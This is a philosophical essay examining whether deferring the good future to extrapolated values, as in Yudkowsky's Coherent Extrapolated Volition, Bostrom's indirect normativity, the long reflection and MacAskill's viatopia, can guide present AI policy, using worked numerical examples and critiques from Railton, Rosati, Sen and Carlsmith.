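# Deferring to extrapolated values: does it evade present choices, public support and scrutiny?

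## What it means to leave the good future to extrapolated values

Some writers on advanced AI and the long-term future decline to say what a good future contains. They would leave that to extrapolated values, meaning what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be. Deferral here means leaving the question to such values, or to later reflection, instead of answering it now.

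The best-known version of this idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky asked how people should use a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being, if somebody could build and control one. He proposed that the machine should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and then act only where those wishes agree.

### Fred and the two boxes

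Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get what he wants.

Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what has gone wrong. Fred would have been happier with box B. He will look back and wish he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. If he had known one simple fact, he would have asked for box B. The fourth account matters most for what follows because it can be extended from one missing fact to a thousand, then to arguments Fred has never heard, and then to an education he never had.

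Yudkowsky extends the example by making Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asking what the code of a "Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky's term for an AI that is good for people) should look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer. He would also have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Different possible future Freds would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those men as himself. He still has relevant wishes, though. He would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

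Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the gap between a present self and its extrapolated wishes, and he measures it by how hard the wish would be to explain. At short distance, the present self would readily agree once somebody explained the wish, as in the box B example. At medium distance, the present self would agree only after long education and argument, but the wish would then look obvious in hindsight. At long distance, the present self would find the wish incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

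Between human beings, he allowed only short-distance extrapolation. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions apply to a superintelligence, and his proposal extrapolates to at least medium distance. Much of the later dispute is about this longer reach. At short distance, deferring to what somebody would want is hardly more than ordinary helpfulness, like bringing a friend lemonade when the orange juice has run out. It becomes contentious as the distance grows and the person the machine acts for can no longer confirm its guess.

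### From one person's volition to humanity's

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone alive. Yudkowsky defines it as what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

The two-box case already illustrates knowing more. For thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. His example for the third condition is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder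 out of Fred's volition, and he classes this as a medium-distance judgement. The fourth condition, growing up together, is there because people change one another's minds, which a model of what each person would become alone in a padded cell would leave out.

"Coherent" covers what happens when billions of extrapolated wishes conflict. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of wishes to count, not just the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Where wishes do not converge, the AI should leave the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives an example. However far people's wishes are extrapolated, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people may never agree on pizza toppings. So the AI should prevent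 the first and not interfere with the second. The entry on CEV at LessWrong, a discussion site for this circle of writers, quotes Yudkowsky on a common misreading. "Coherent" means only that the AI is restricted to acting on the parts of human wishes that cohere, not that human wishes will cohere.

The 2004 paper also had the AI heed a "no" from our distant future selves more readily than a "yes". For example, an 80% chance that they will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anybody destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same document, Yudkowsky changed his mind about where such rules belong. He had confused a pleasant arrangement for people to live under with a procedure for finding out which arrangement they want, and the rules about influence belonged mainly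 to the arrangement.

The procedure, which he calls an initial dynamic, works out what people would want and may then replace itself. Its purpose, he wrote, is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The result might be a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or a finding that people do not want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes at all, in which case the system shuts itself down in an orderly way. He made the first step collective because a collective procedure can later hand all power to individuals, while one that began by granting each person a separate wish could never revise the rules between them. CEV thus leaves open what the good future contains and most of the method for finding out, and the programmers have to supply only the first version of that method.

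Arbital adds a restriction that the 2004 paper lacks. It treats CEV as far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI, which should do some limited job instead. It proposes CEV as something people can agree in advance to do next, once they are out of immediate danger.

### Indirect normativity, the long reflection and their opposite

CEV belongs to a family of approaches that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity and discussed in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). In these approaches, an AI's designers give it a method for finding the right values instead of a list of values, since they may not know what they truly want. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts this with direct specification and gives, as one example of such a method, referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading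 group's notes on Bostrom's book, describes indirect normativity as outsourcing the problem of specifying what the AI should do.

The term "indirect normativity" is older than the book. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) already credits it to Bostrom. The post tries to turn the idea into an exact goal. To Christiano's knowledge, it was the first such goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

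In the long reflection, living people do the work. *Quotes about the long reflection* reproduces a definition in which human civilisation spends thousands of years, perhaps with improved cognitive abilities, working out what is ultimately of value before it makes any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. The definition cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who discussed the idea in 2018. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, made it the second of three phases in a plan for humanity in his book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity first reaches a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe, one that would destroy its long-term potential, is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only after that does it set about achieving its potential. MacAskill has since proposed viatopia, his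 name for a halfway stage from which a society would have good prospects of reaching one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody there yet knows what such a future contains.

Under CEV, the AI predicts where people's reflection would lead and acts on the prediction, so nobody needs to have done the reflecting. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would do harm by displaying its reasoning, because people ought to invent their own philosophies. In a long reflection, actual people do the arguing, and they can make mistakes, lose interest or vote to stop. The two approaches can overlap, though. Yudkowsky's favourite use for CEV was as a temporary home that would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", which comes close to a long reflection protected by an AI.

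All of them exclude a blueprint, a description given in advance of what the good society or future contains. Yudkowsky mocked blueprints written for machines as "Ten Commandments" and "Four Great Moral Principles". Arbital mentions a respectable example, an instruction to optimise liberal democratic values. It also mentions an alarming one, in which ancient Greeks with a superintelligence would have told it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle.

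Advocating deferral involves taking positions, just as drawing up a blueprint does. CEV as Arbital presents it starts from all living humans, and includes animals or the dead only if the living would want that on reflection. It assumes that people's judgement improves as they learn facts, weigh more arguments and know themselves better. A long reflection presupposes a world safe enough to wait in. Some of these commitments are controversial, but they concern procedure. A reader could accept all of them and still not know whether people in the good future have bodies, raise children, own property or die.

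### Three charges

Critics find that blank suspicious or useless, and they have more than one reason.

The guidance objection is that deferring to extrapolated values does not tell anyone what to do now. Nobody can work out humanity's extrapolated volition without a superintelligence, and the reflection Ord proposes begins only after humanity has made itself safe. Meanwhile, legislatures vote on AI bills and laboratories decide what to train. A reviewer of Bostrom's book at the website Fourmilab found such ideas interesting, but doubted that they would yield clear policy choices before AI arrived, after which it would be too late to correct them.

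The motivation charge is that a future nobody has described cannot win effort or public support. The critic holds that people give money, march and make sacrifices for things they can picture, and that they cannot picture "whatever we would want if we knew more". Yudkowsky did little to help them picture it. He told readers that something about the far future was guaranteed to horrify them, however good things became, much as the year 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. On SL4, a mailing list where people discussed his work, he set a price of $10 for 48 hours of speculation about what kind of world CEV would create, or $1000 for an unlimited pass. He worried that such speculation would distract from the technical work, and he kept pointing out problems free. A critic can answer that the public might have cared about the speculation he discouraged.

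The scrutiny charge is that deferral spares its advocates from disclosing and defending their own hopes for the future, which people who want to influence the whole future presumably have. On Arbital, an imagined objector makes a version of this complaint, saying that whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes is deciding what the AI will do, and that any claim to a higher justice is sophistry. Yudkowsky recalled that when he was younger he avoided the question of what a Friendly AI should value and "took refuge in Friendly AI structure". He thought this habit had served him well because it led him to hand the question back to humanity, but a critic could take "refuge" to mean evasion.

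Critics often raise these complaints together, but any one of them can apply to a proposal without the others. Under a rule that no government should permit an irreversible step into space before a long public debate, a minister would clearly have to refuse a licence, but it is hard to imagine a crowd turning out to support the rule. A movement could fill halls by promising that humanity will choose its own destiny, while its founders privately hope, and deliberately never say, that humanity will choose to leave biology behind. That movement can motivate people, but it fully deserves the charge of evading scrutiny. An advocate can also be candid without offering guidance on present choices. Yudkowsky published a list of what he values in people, from love and laughter to naughtiness and "juvenile mischief", and added that he would decline to help with some things even if humanity coherently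 wanted them, but none of this helps a legislator decide how to vote on an AI bill.

The charges also need different kinds of evidence. Whether an unknown standard can guide a choice is mostly a question about reasoning under uncertainty, which examples and some arithmetic can help answer. Whether undescribed futures fail to motivate people is a question for psychology and political history. The scrutiny charge depends on what particular advocates have said and left unsaid. Addressing one charge can also make another worse. An advocate who publishes a frank account of the future he hopes for meets the demand for disclosure, but may lose every supporter who hoped for something else.

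## Whether an unknown standard can guide a choice made now

According to the guidance charge, a standard guides a choice only if the person choosing can estimate how it ranks the options, and nobody today can consult extrapolated values. It seems to follow that extrapolated values do not rank today's options, and that a legislator who promises to follow them still has no idea how to vote on an AI bill.

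The two premises use different verbs, though, and the conclusion depends on the difference. The family of an unconscious man can't consult him, but they can often make a sensible estimate of what treatment he would want from what they know of him. To reach the conclusion, the critic has to show that nobody can even estimate extrapolated values, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can consult them.

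### Guessing at a verdict

The bolder claim is false for some questions. We can know without a superintelligence that Fred the hunter-gatherer would object to a solar system full of paperclips. In discussing how detailed the extrapolation would have to be, Yudkowsky even wondered whether present-day people, guessing from very crude models and very little information, might already predict some of the result correctly. He expected people's wishes to converge most reliably where the need was most obvious.

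Philosophers have recommended similar guesses for private decisions. The moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", by which, as Loeb (1995) reports, he meant roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is weighing a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. The professor can answer without undergoing the therapy, by thinking about what he knows of Los Angeles and which of his reservations would look silly if he examined them. He may guess wrong, but he can use the standard to choose without knowing for certain which job it favors.

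The professor has an easy case because his corrected self would be close to his present one. Besides distance, Yudkowsky named two things that make an extrapolated wish hard to use. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that a man has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when the man would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't get it. Learning more about a muddled man may not help, because he may have no consistent wish to discover.

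When the extrapolation has too much spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction), Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending rather than guess, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. A legislature is in a worse position because leaving a bill pending keeps the existing law in force, which was one of the options it had to choose between.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines theories on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Rosati notes that such theories seem to provide a standard for comparing very different lives "even if we cannot employ that standard in making our choices". A standard like this can be correct but useless for choosing. The best lottery ticket to buy is the one that will win, but knowing this doesn't help anyone pick a ticket.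 So even if the guidance charge succeeds completely, deferral could still be right about what makes a future good, though its advocates would need another way to choose.

### Two acts and two candidates

A numerical example shows how much the choice depends on that something else. Suppose a government has one large research grant to award. Act *a* is to spend it on slowing human ageing, and act *b* is to spend it on reducing the suffering of wild animals. The officials want to do whatever humanity would favour after long reflection, and they have two candidates for what that is. On the human candidate, people would come to care most about longer human lives, so *a* scores 10 and *b* scores 0. On the animal candidate, people would come to care most about wild animals, so the scores are reversed.

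Let *p* be the officials' credence, or degree of belief, in the human candidate. The expected score of *a* is 10*p*, and that of *b* is 10(1 − *p*). If *p* is 50%, the acts tie at 5. If *p* is 70%, *a* leads by 7 to 3, and if *p* is 30%, *b* leads by the same margin. The officials are equally committed to extrapolated values in all three cases. The results differ only because *p* differs, and the officials' commitment does not determine *p*.

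To estimate what people would come to value, officials will have to think about ageing and animals. An official who asks whether people would come to care about the suffering of wild animals will probably start by considering whether that suffering matters. A colleague who has no interest in extrapolated values and just asks which grant is better would go through much the same arguments, which supports the critic's case.

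Arbital uses an example of two honest scientists to show how people who disagree about values might still agree on CEV, but the example inadvertently shows the difficulty of using an unknown standard to guide a present choice. Millikan believes that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would want the other's figure programmed into an AI, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass by sound scientific reasoning. That would settle what to build, but it wouldn't help an engineer who needs the mass today and has two figures that differ by a factor of a million.

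Still, deferring to extrapolated values can change what the officials do, because it changes what they should treat as evidence. Suppose they start with *p* at 70% and then learn that people who study the lives of wild animals for years tend to switch from favouring *a* to favouring *b*. An official who thinks only present preferences count can ignore this, but one who defers to extrapolated values has to consider it, because it is a small sample of how learning changes people's opinions.

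Suppose she thinks this pattern is three times as likely if the animal candidate is correct as it is if the human candidate is correct. Her odds on the human candidate then fall from 7:3 to 7:9, which puts *p* at about 44%, and *b* leads by roughly 5.6 to 4.4. Any ratio above 7/3 would reverse the ranking. She should be suspicious of her ratio, since people who spend years studying wild animals probably cared about them to begin with. If so, the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, and *a* may stay ahead.

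A legislator who means to follow her extrapolated values can apply the same test to herself. In an example on Arbital, someone wants the law to ban green shoes and believes he wants this out of the goodness of his heart. A printout of his emotions would show a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change his mind. Nobody can produce that printout yet, but the legislator has a reason to check her motives before she votes, and she can already begin to do so.

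The example also assumes that 10 points for longer human lives are worth as much as 10 points for relieving animals, which neither candidate settles. Wild animals are very numerous, and someone might argue that if they matter at all, the stakes are ten times as high, so *b* should score 100 on the animal candidate. With *p* at 70%, *b* would then lead by 30 to 7, and *a* would lead only if *p* were above 10/11, or about 91%. An official could be fairly sure of what humanity would want and still fund the wrong project because she misjudged how the two scores compare.

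Some choices don't depend on either the scale or *p*. Burning the money would be worse than either *a* or *b* on both candidates, so the officials can rule it out whatever their credence. This is also how Fred can know that he doesn't want the paperclips. Advocates of keeping options open look for acts that do tolerably well on every candidate, but the grant as described has to go to one project or the other.

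### Where Yudkowsky means CEV to apply

Yudkowsky conceded part of the critic's point in 2004. Explaining why anyone should care about extrapolated volition, he wrote that we "cannot ask our volitions for an answer" if that is the only method of answering we know. He described his own moral thinking as chipping away at the question and waiting for a good idea. CEV would extrapolate from this thinking, so if people stopped doing it and only asked what their better selves would say, there would be nothing to extrapolate from.

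He made a related point about wisdom using an invented word, "flongy". Nobody can ask how they would define it if they were flongier without already having some idea of what it means. Likewise, the people who build CEV have to start from their present judgement of what makes a person wiser. They also have to decide whose wishes count and by how much. A comment on Arbital's page lists several proposals, including equal weight for every living person, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and weight in proportion to present influence. To settle this by consulting humanity's extrapolated volition, the builders would first have to know whose volitions to extrapolate.

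Yudkowsky did not want people to obey even a CEV that was already running. In answer to the sixth question in his Q&A, about what happens if someone disagrees with it, he wrote that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to move his opinions towards it. He needed to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote". He was not entirely consistent, since in the same answer he called it silly and dangerous to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. Anyone who does so, he argued, is inventing objections to a good answer they would otherwise have reached.

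His writings also suggest a more direct reply, that CEV is meant as a goal for a future AI and not as a rule for daily conduct. Arbital reserves it for a later machine than the first advanced AI, and only if its builders are extremely confident that they can make it pursue a complicated goal. They would need to have already built an AI that can learn what its operators know they mean, and to run CEV on top of that. Arbital doesn't say that CEV is not a rule for daily conduct. The 2004 paper comes closer to saying so, because it limits how far people may extrapolate one another's wishes. But the reply is a fair reading of both, and if it is right, CEV's failure to tell a legislator how to vote would not be a flaw.

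The reply works for CEV as a plan for a machine, though people still need some other way to decide in the meantime. But Arbital also uses extrapolated volition in a theory of what moral words mean, which the reply doesn't cover. According to this theory, people who ask what is right are asking what they would want if they had complete information, had weighed every argument, and fully understood and controlled their own minds. If the theory is true, the legislator who asks how she ought to vote on the AI bill is already asking about her extrapolated volition, and she can't put the question off until somebody builds the machine.

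### The informed self as adviser

Philosophers worked on theories of this kind, which Rosati calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, well before anyone proposed CEV. Peter Railton's version deals most directly with present choices. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) applied it to a person's own good and not, at that stage, to morality. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. He then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

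The question is roundabout because asking what A+ wants for himself would run into what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, in which the imagined improvement changes the facts the question was about. A+ has no use for an encyclopedia, since he already knows everything in it, but A may badly need one. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which Railton tries to avoid the problem by having A+ address A's actual condition. This matters for the guidance charge because an ideal adviser needn't describe a perfect life and can instead rank the options a particular person has, including bad ones.

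Railton's example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, who does know, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, because milk would make him worse. Lonnie can't ask Lonnie-Plus, but he can try things and notice how he feels, and Railton thought that people's wants often move towards their real interests in this way. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) argues against Railton's account, which it summarises as treating those interests as natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On this account, people can therefore gather evidence about their interests.

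People can learn from experience what their informed selves would want, but they learn most from small, repeated choices, where they need the theory least. Lonnie can drink the milk, regret it and order water. A society deciding whether to settle other star systems, or to let people redesign their minds, may get only one attempt, and the decision may change the people who judge the result.

Rosati doubts that the ideal adviser would have any authority over the person he advises. She argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) reports in a review of her paper. A+ may have come to care about very different things on the way to knowing everything, so A may reasonably wonder why he should listen. Rosati also objects, as Beaulieu (1997) explains in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that the theory identifies a person with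 her current motives, even though these can conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Someone who is timid and wishes she were brave may get advice suited to a timid woman. Beaulieu answers that the theory can count such ideals among a person's motives. CEV already does something like this when it extrapolates people towards who they wish they were. Counting ideals also helps with guidance, because people usually know something about their own ideals and so already have part of the evidence about what their adviser would recommend.

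Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self is possible. To compare two lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and that may take a particular temperament. The qualities that let someone appreciate life in a convent may prevent them from appreciating life on a trading floor. If no single person could appreciate every life, there is no adviser whose opinion anyone could estimate. This is a serious problem for a theory of what a person's good consists in, but less serious for the Harvard professor, who is comparing two jobs and only needs to imagine someone who understands both.

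Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks which adviser to imagine. He considers the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it, and he pictures himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, for reasons that the present Joe can't follow. When the present Joe asks whether the patterns are conscious, the nearest short answer is no. The present Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. The example leaves open whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone wrong somewhere along the way.

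Carlsmith doesn't think the facts alone can settle which idealised attitudes an altruist should defer to. A novel might turn people into egoists without containing any falsehood or error of logic. Whether the altruist's idealised self has read it greatly affects what that self wants, and somebody has to decide whether reading it counts as learning or as brainwashing. If the altruist decides by his present attitudes, he may be as confused about idealisation as he is about everything else. If he leaves it to his idealised attitudes, his reasoning is circular, because he first needs to know which idealised attitudes to use. He can hope that all reasonable procedures produce the same attitudes, and perhaps they do.

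When the officials deciding on the research grant gave the human candidate a credence of 70%, they assumed that there was a fact about what humanity would want and that they were uncertain about it. If the result of reflection depends on which books people read first, there may be no such fact. The 70% might then be the share of possible reflections that end in favour of longer human lives, and the officials would have to explain why a majority of imaginary reflections should settle where the money goes.

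Even if extrapolation gave a single clear answer, people would still have something to decide. Carlsmith mentions a friend who worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, writing, "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." He also describes an agent who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who then gets full information. Under her rule, she should now do whatever she would do in exactly her present situation, which is what she is trying to decide, so at some point she has to choose without looking up the answer. Yudkowsky had earlier reached a similar conclusion, saying that extrapolation needs people who are already answering questions for themselves.

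Carlsmith still finds idealised selves useful. He is confident that no plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, and he thinks it reasonable to treat such selves as possible advisers and to trust some more than others. He loses confidence as they become stranger. This fits the professor's and the officials' cases reasonably well. An imagined adviser is useful where the present chooser can follow the advice, but by the time the adviser gets to the patterns of light, the chooser has to decide whether to trust it.

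### Comparing options without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized political philosophy that begins by describing perfectly just institutions. He argued that people choosing between real arrangements don't need such a description, and that having one would not be enough. One can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. And being certain that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture ever painted doesn't tell someone whether to prefer a Picasso or a Dalí.

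Sen argued that an option can resemble the ideal without being nearly as good, so the option closer to the ideal is not always the better one. For example, a person who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red wine.

The argument weakens the critic's position if the critic wants a blueprint instead. Sen pointed out that people who campaigned against slavery did not believe abolition would make the world perfectly just. They compared a world with slavery to one without it, which did not require a complete account of the good society. An advocate of deferral can assess an AI bill in the same way, and she does not have to describe life in the year 3000 first. A blueprint might not help her choose between two bills anyway, because both could fall far short of it in different ways.

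Sen's argument is also a problem for deferral. If the legislator can compare the bills without knowing the ideal, she can do it without mentioning extrapolated values, and an advocate who still mentions them should explain what they add. The argument also implies that knowing the ideal would not be enough. If an oracle told her exactly which future humanity would choose after a long reflection, she would still have to work out which of two imperfect bills was better, and the one that made the present look more like that future might be the worse of the two. Railton's adviser avoids this difficulty because he ranks the options a person actually has, but an advocate who can only point to a distant best future still faces it.

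But the mountains are an easy case, because everyone agrees on what height is and how to measure it. The abolitionists had to win an argument about whose suffering counted before the comparison could persuade anyone. The officials with the research grant are in a similar position. They can compare *a* with *b* without knowing the ideal future, but they must first decide how much a wild animal's suffering matters, and their two candidates differ on that question.

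## Near-term policies derived from deferral

The officials with the research grant could rule out burning the money because both of their candidates rated it worst. Advocates of deferral think they can use the same reasoning to recommend acts as well as rule them out. Some things are useful for reaching almost any good future, so people who don't know which future to aim for can still agree to pursue those things first. This is the main answer to the guidance charge, and MacAskill's proposal for viatopia is a recent attempt to spell it out.

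### Viatopia and its lists

MacAskill explains the idea in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He also compares it to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should go but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

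MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, which he rejects because past utopias look dreadful to later generations. The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a picture of where society should end up. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he doubts that it can cope with the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and somebody will have to decide which to tackle first.

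MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls to say what should come first. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, and offers five: material abundance, advanced science and technology, enough coordination to prevent wars and other destructive contests, the capacity to benefit from trade, and a very small risk of catastrophe.

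A second list covers what a society needs to steer. Such a society should keep many different futures possible, and encourage and help people to reflect on their values. Its public debates should let better arguments win over time, and its decision-making should help people get what they value. All of this should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. MacAskill calls both lists provisional.

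MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the EA Forum version of the same essay, adds a stricter definition in a note. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If such an outcome scores 100, a society needs an expected value of at least 50 to qualify. One with a 60% chance of reaching that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. Applying this test requires scoring outcomes, and deferral leaves open how to score them, so near-term policy has to be based on the lists instead.

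David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The analogy with the teenager suggests an answer, since parents who can't predict a child's career can still choose a decent school. But parents can learn from watching other children grow up, while nobody has watched another civilisation go through this. Wei Dai, who has written about the long reflection for years, objected to the item about better arguments. He wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. A government could still adopt that item in part, by protecting critics or publishing data, without ruling on who is right, but it would have no assurance that the better side was winning.

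### Faster or slower

MacAskill tests piecemeal reform by asking whether people should speed up AI, to cure disease and reach abundance as soon as possible, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He says that piecemeal reform gives people no way to decide, or may lead them to choose short-term gains that make the long term worse.

The essay doesn't answer the question either. Its first list includes material abundance and technological capability, which are reasons to go faster, and very low catastrophic risk, which is a reason to go slower. Most items on the second list are also reasons to go slower. A legislator voting on an AI bill has to give up some of one item to get more of another. Even if every good future needs all of them, she can't work out from a list how much of each to give up.

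Two days after MacAskill posted the essay, a commenter named Simon raised a related objection. He pointed out that piecemeal reformers plausibly want the same primary goods, and asked for examples where the two approaches recommend different actions. Ord replied to another part of Simon's comment, about whether markets could lead to a good future, but did not answer this question. The question is fair, because if the two approaches always recommend the same actions, thinking about distant futures adds nothing to ordinary problem-solving.

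The best examples come from *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay MacAskill had published with Forethought the previous August. It lists dozens of possible actions, though he warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful. One group concerns outer space. He argues that almost all the resources anybody will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that whoever claims them first could shape the future for a very long time. So he suggests that new laws and treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. The people who might negotiate such a clause don't discuss it seriously, presumably because they think rapid settlement of space is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years.

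This does give Simon a case where the two approaches recommend different acts. A reformer who took the most urgent problems first would not get to interstellar law for a very long time, while MacAskill wants the clause now, when he thinks it would meet little resistance. He could be wrong about the need for it, but the recommendations would still differ.

He also proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless renewed. They might lapse after 20 years, or after a set amount of computation, since AI could pack a great deal of change into a few months. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and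 those came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks temporary arrangements suit questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights to give AI systems.

If the legislator's bill grants or denies rights to AI systems, she can add an expiry date without knowing what humanity would want on reflection. This answers Simon less well than the space clause does, because a piecemeal reformer who expects to make mistakes would also want an expiry date.

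In the 2025 essay, MacAskill leans towards slowing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so fast that institutions can't keep up. Slowing it would delay many momentous decisions at once. He suggests mandatory safety tests for any AI used in AI development, and international limits on how many chips or power stations each country builds per year. He admits that a country that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and that laws against fast progress in software would be hard to enforce. But he expects most leaders to prefer a slower pace, since they could easily lose power in an economy that doubled every six months.

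In the same essay, MacAskill also says democracies could speed up their own AI development by removing unnecessary regulation, to stop autocracies from dominating. A country that was far enough ahead could then slow down at the crucial time without being overtaken. The legislator might therefore vote to speed AI up this year so that her successors can slow it down later. MacAskill adds that a single country with so much power might itself turn autocratic, which would close off options instead of preserving them. Whether to take that risk depends on what she believes about rival governments, her own government and the technology. Wanting to keep options open gives her a reason to care about these questions, but she can't answer them on that basis alone.

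### When waiting beats a guess

Option value is the worth of being able to choose later, when one may know more about which choice is best. The research grant shows how large it can be. Suppose the officials get a third option, act *c*, which is to hold the money while humanity reflects on whether longer human lives or the suffering of wild animals matters more.

Let *q* be the probability that the reflection succeeds. If it does, the officials pick the right project and score 10, minus 2 for the delay. If it fails, they score 0. The expected score from waiting is 8*q*. Acting at once on a 70% guess has an expected score of 7, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 0.875. If the officials are split evenly between the candidates, acting scores 5 on average, and waiting is better if *q* is above 0.625. Once they are 80% sure, acting scores 8 on average, and waiting is never better, even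 if the reflection is certain to succeed.

These thresholds are high partly because a failed reflection is assumed to leave the officials with nothing. But they might still have the money and be able to act on their original guess, losing only the 2 points for delay. With a 70% guess, they would then average 5 points after a failure, so waiting would be worth 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is more than 7 when *q* is above two thirds.

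| Credence in the likelier candidate | Value of acting now | Waiting is better if failure leaves nothing and *q* is | Waiting is better if failure leaves the original guess and *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | above 0.625 | above 0.4 |
| 70% | 7 | above 0.875 | above about 0.67 |
| 80% | 8 | never | never |

Advocates of a long reflection often argue that the delay loses almost nothing, because a few thousand years are a tiny part of the billions that humanity might have. This argument works only if the reflection can fail harmlessly. Suppose the delay loses nothing at all. In the version where a failure leaves the original guess intact, waiting can't do worse than acting, because the officials either learn the answer or end up where they began. In the version where a failure leaves nothing, waiting is worth 10*q*, and *q* still has to be above 70% to beat a 70% guess.

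The number of candidates also matters. If there were ten, all equally likely and each favouring a different project, a guess would be worth only 1, and waiting would beat it with *q* as low as 0.125. Someone who thinks present-day people have very little idea what is valuable should therefore be more willing to wait, even if she has doubts about the reflection.

### Hanson and the price of a long reflection

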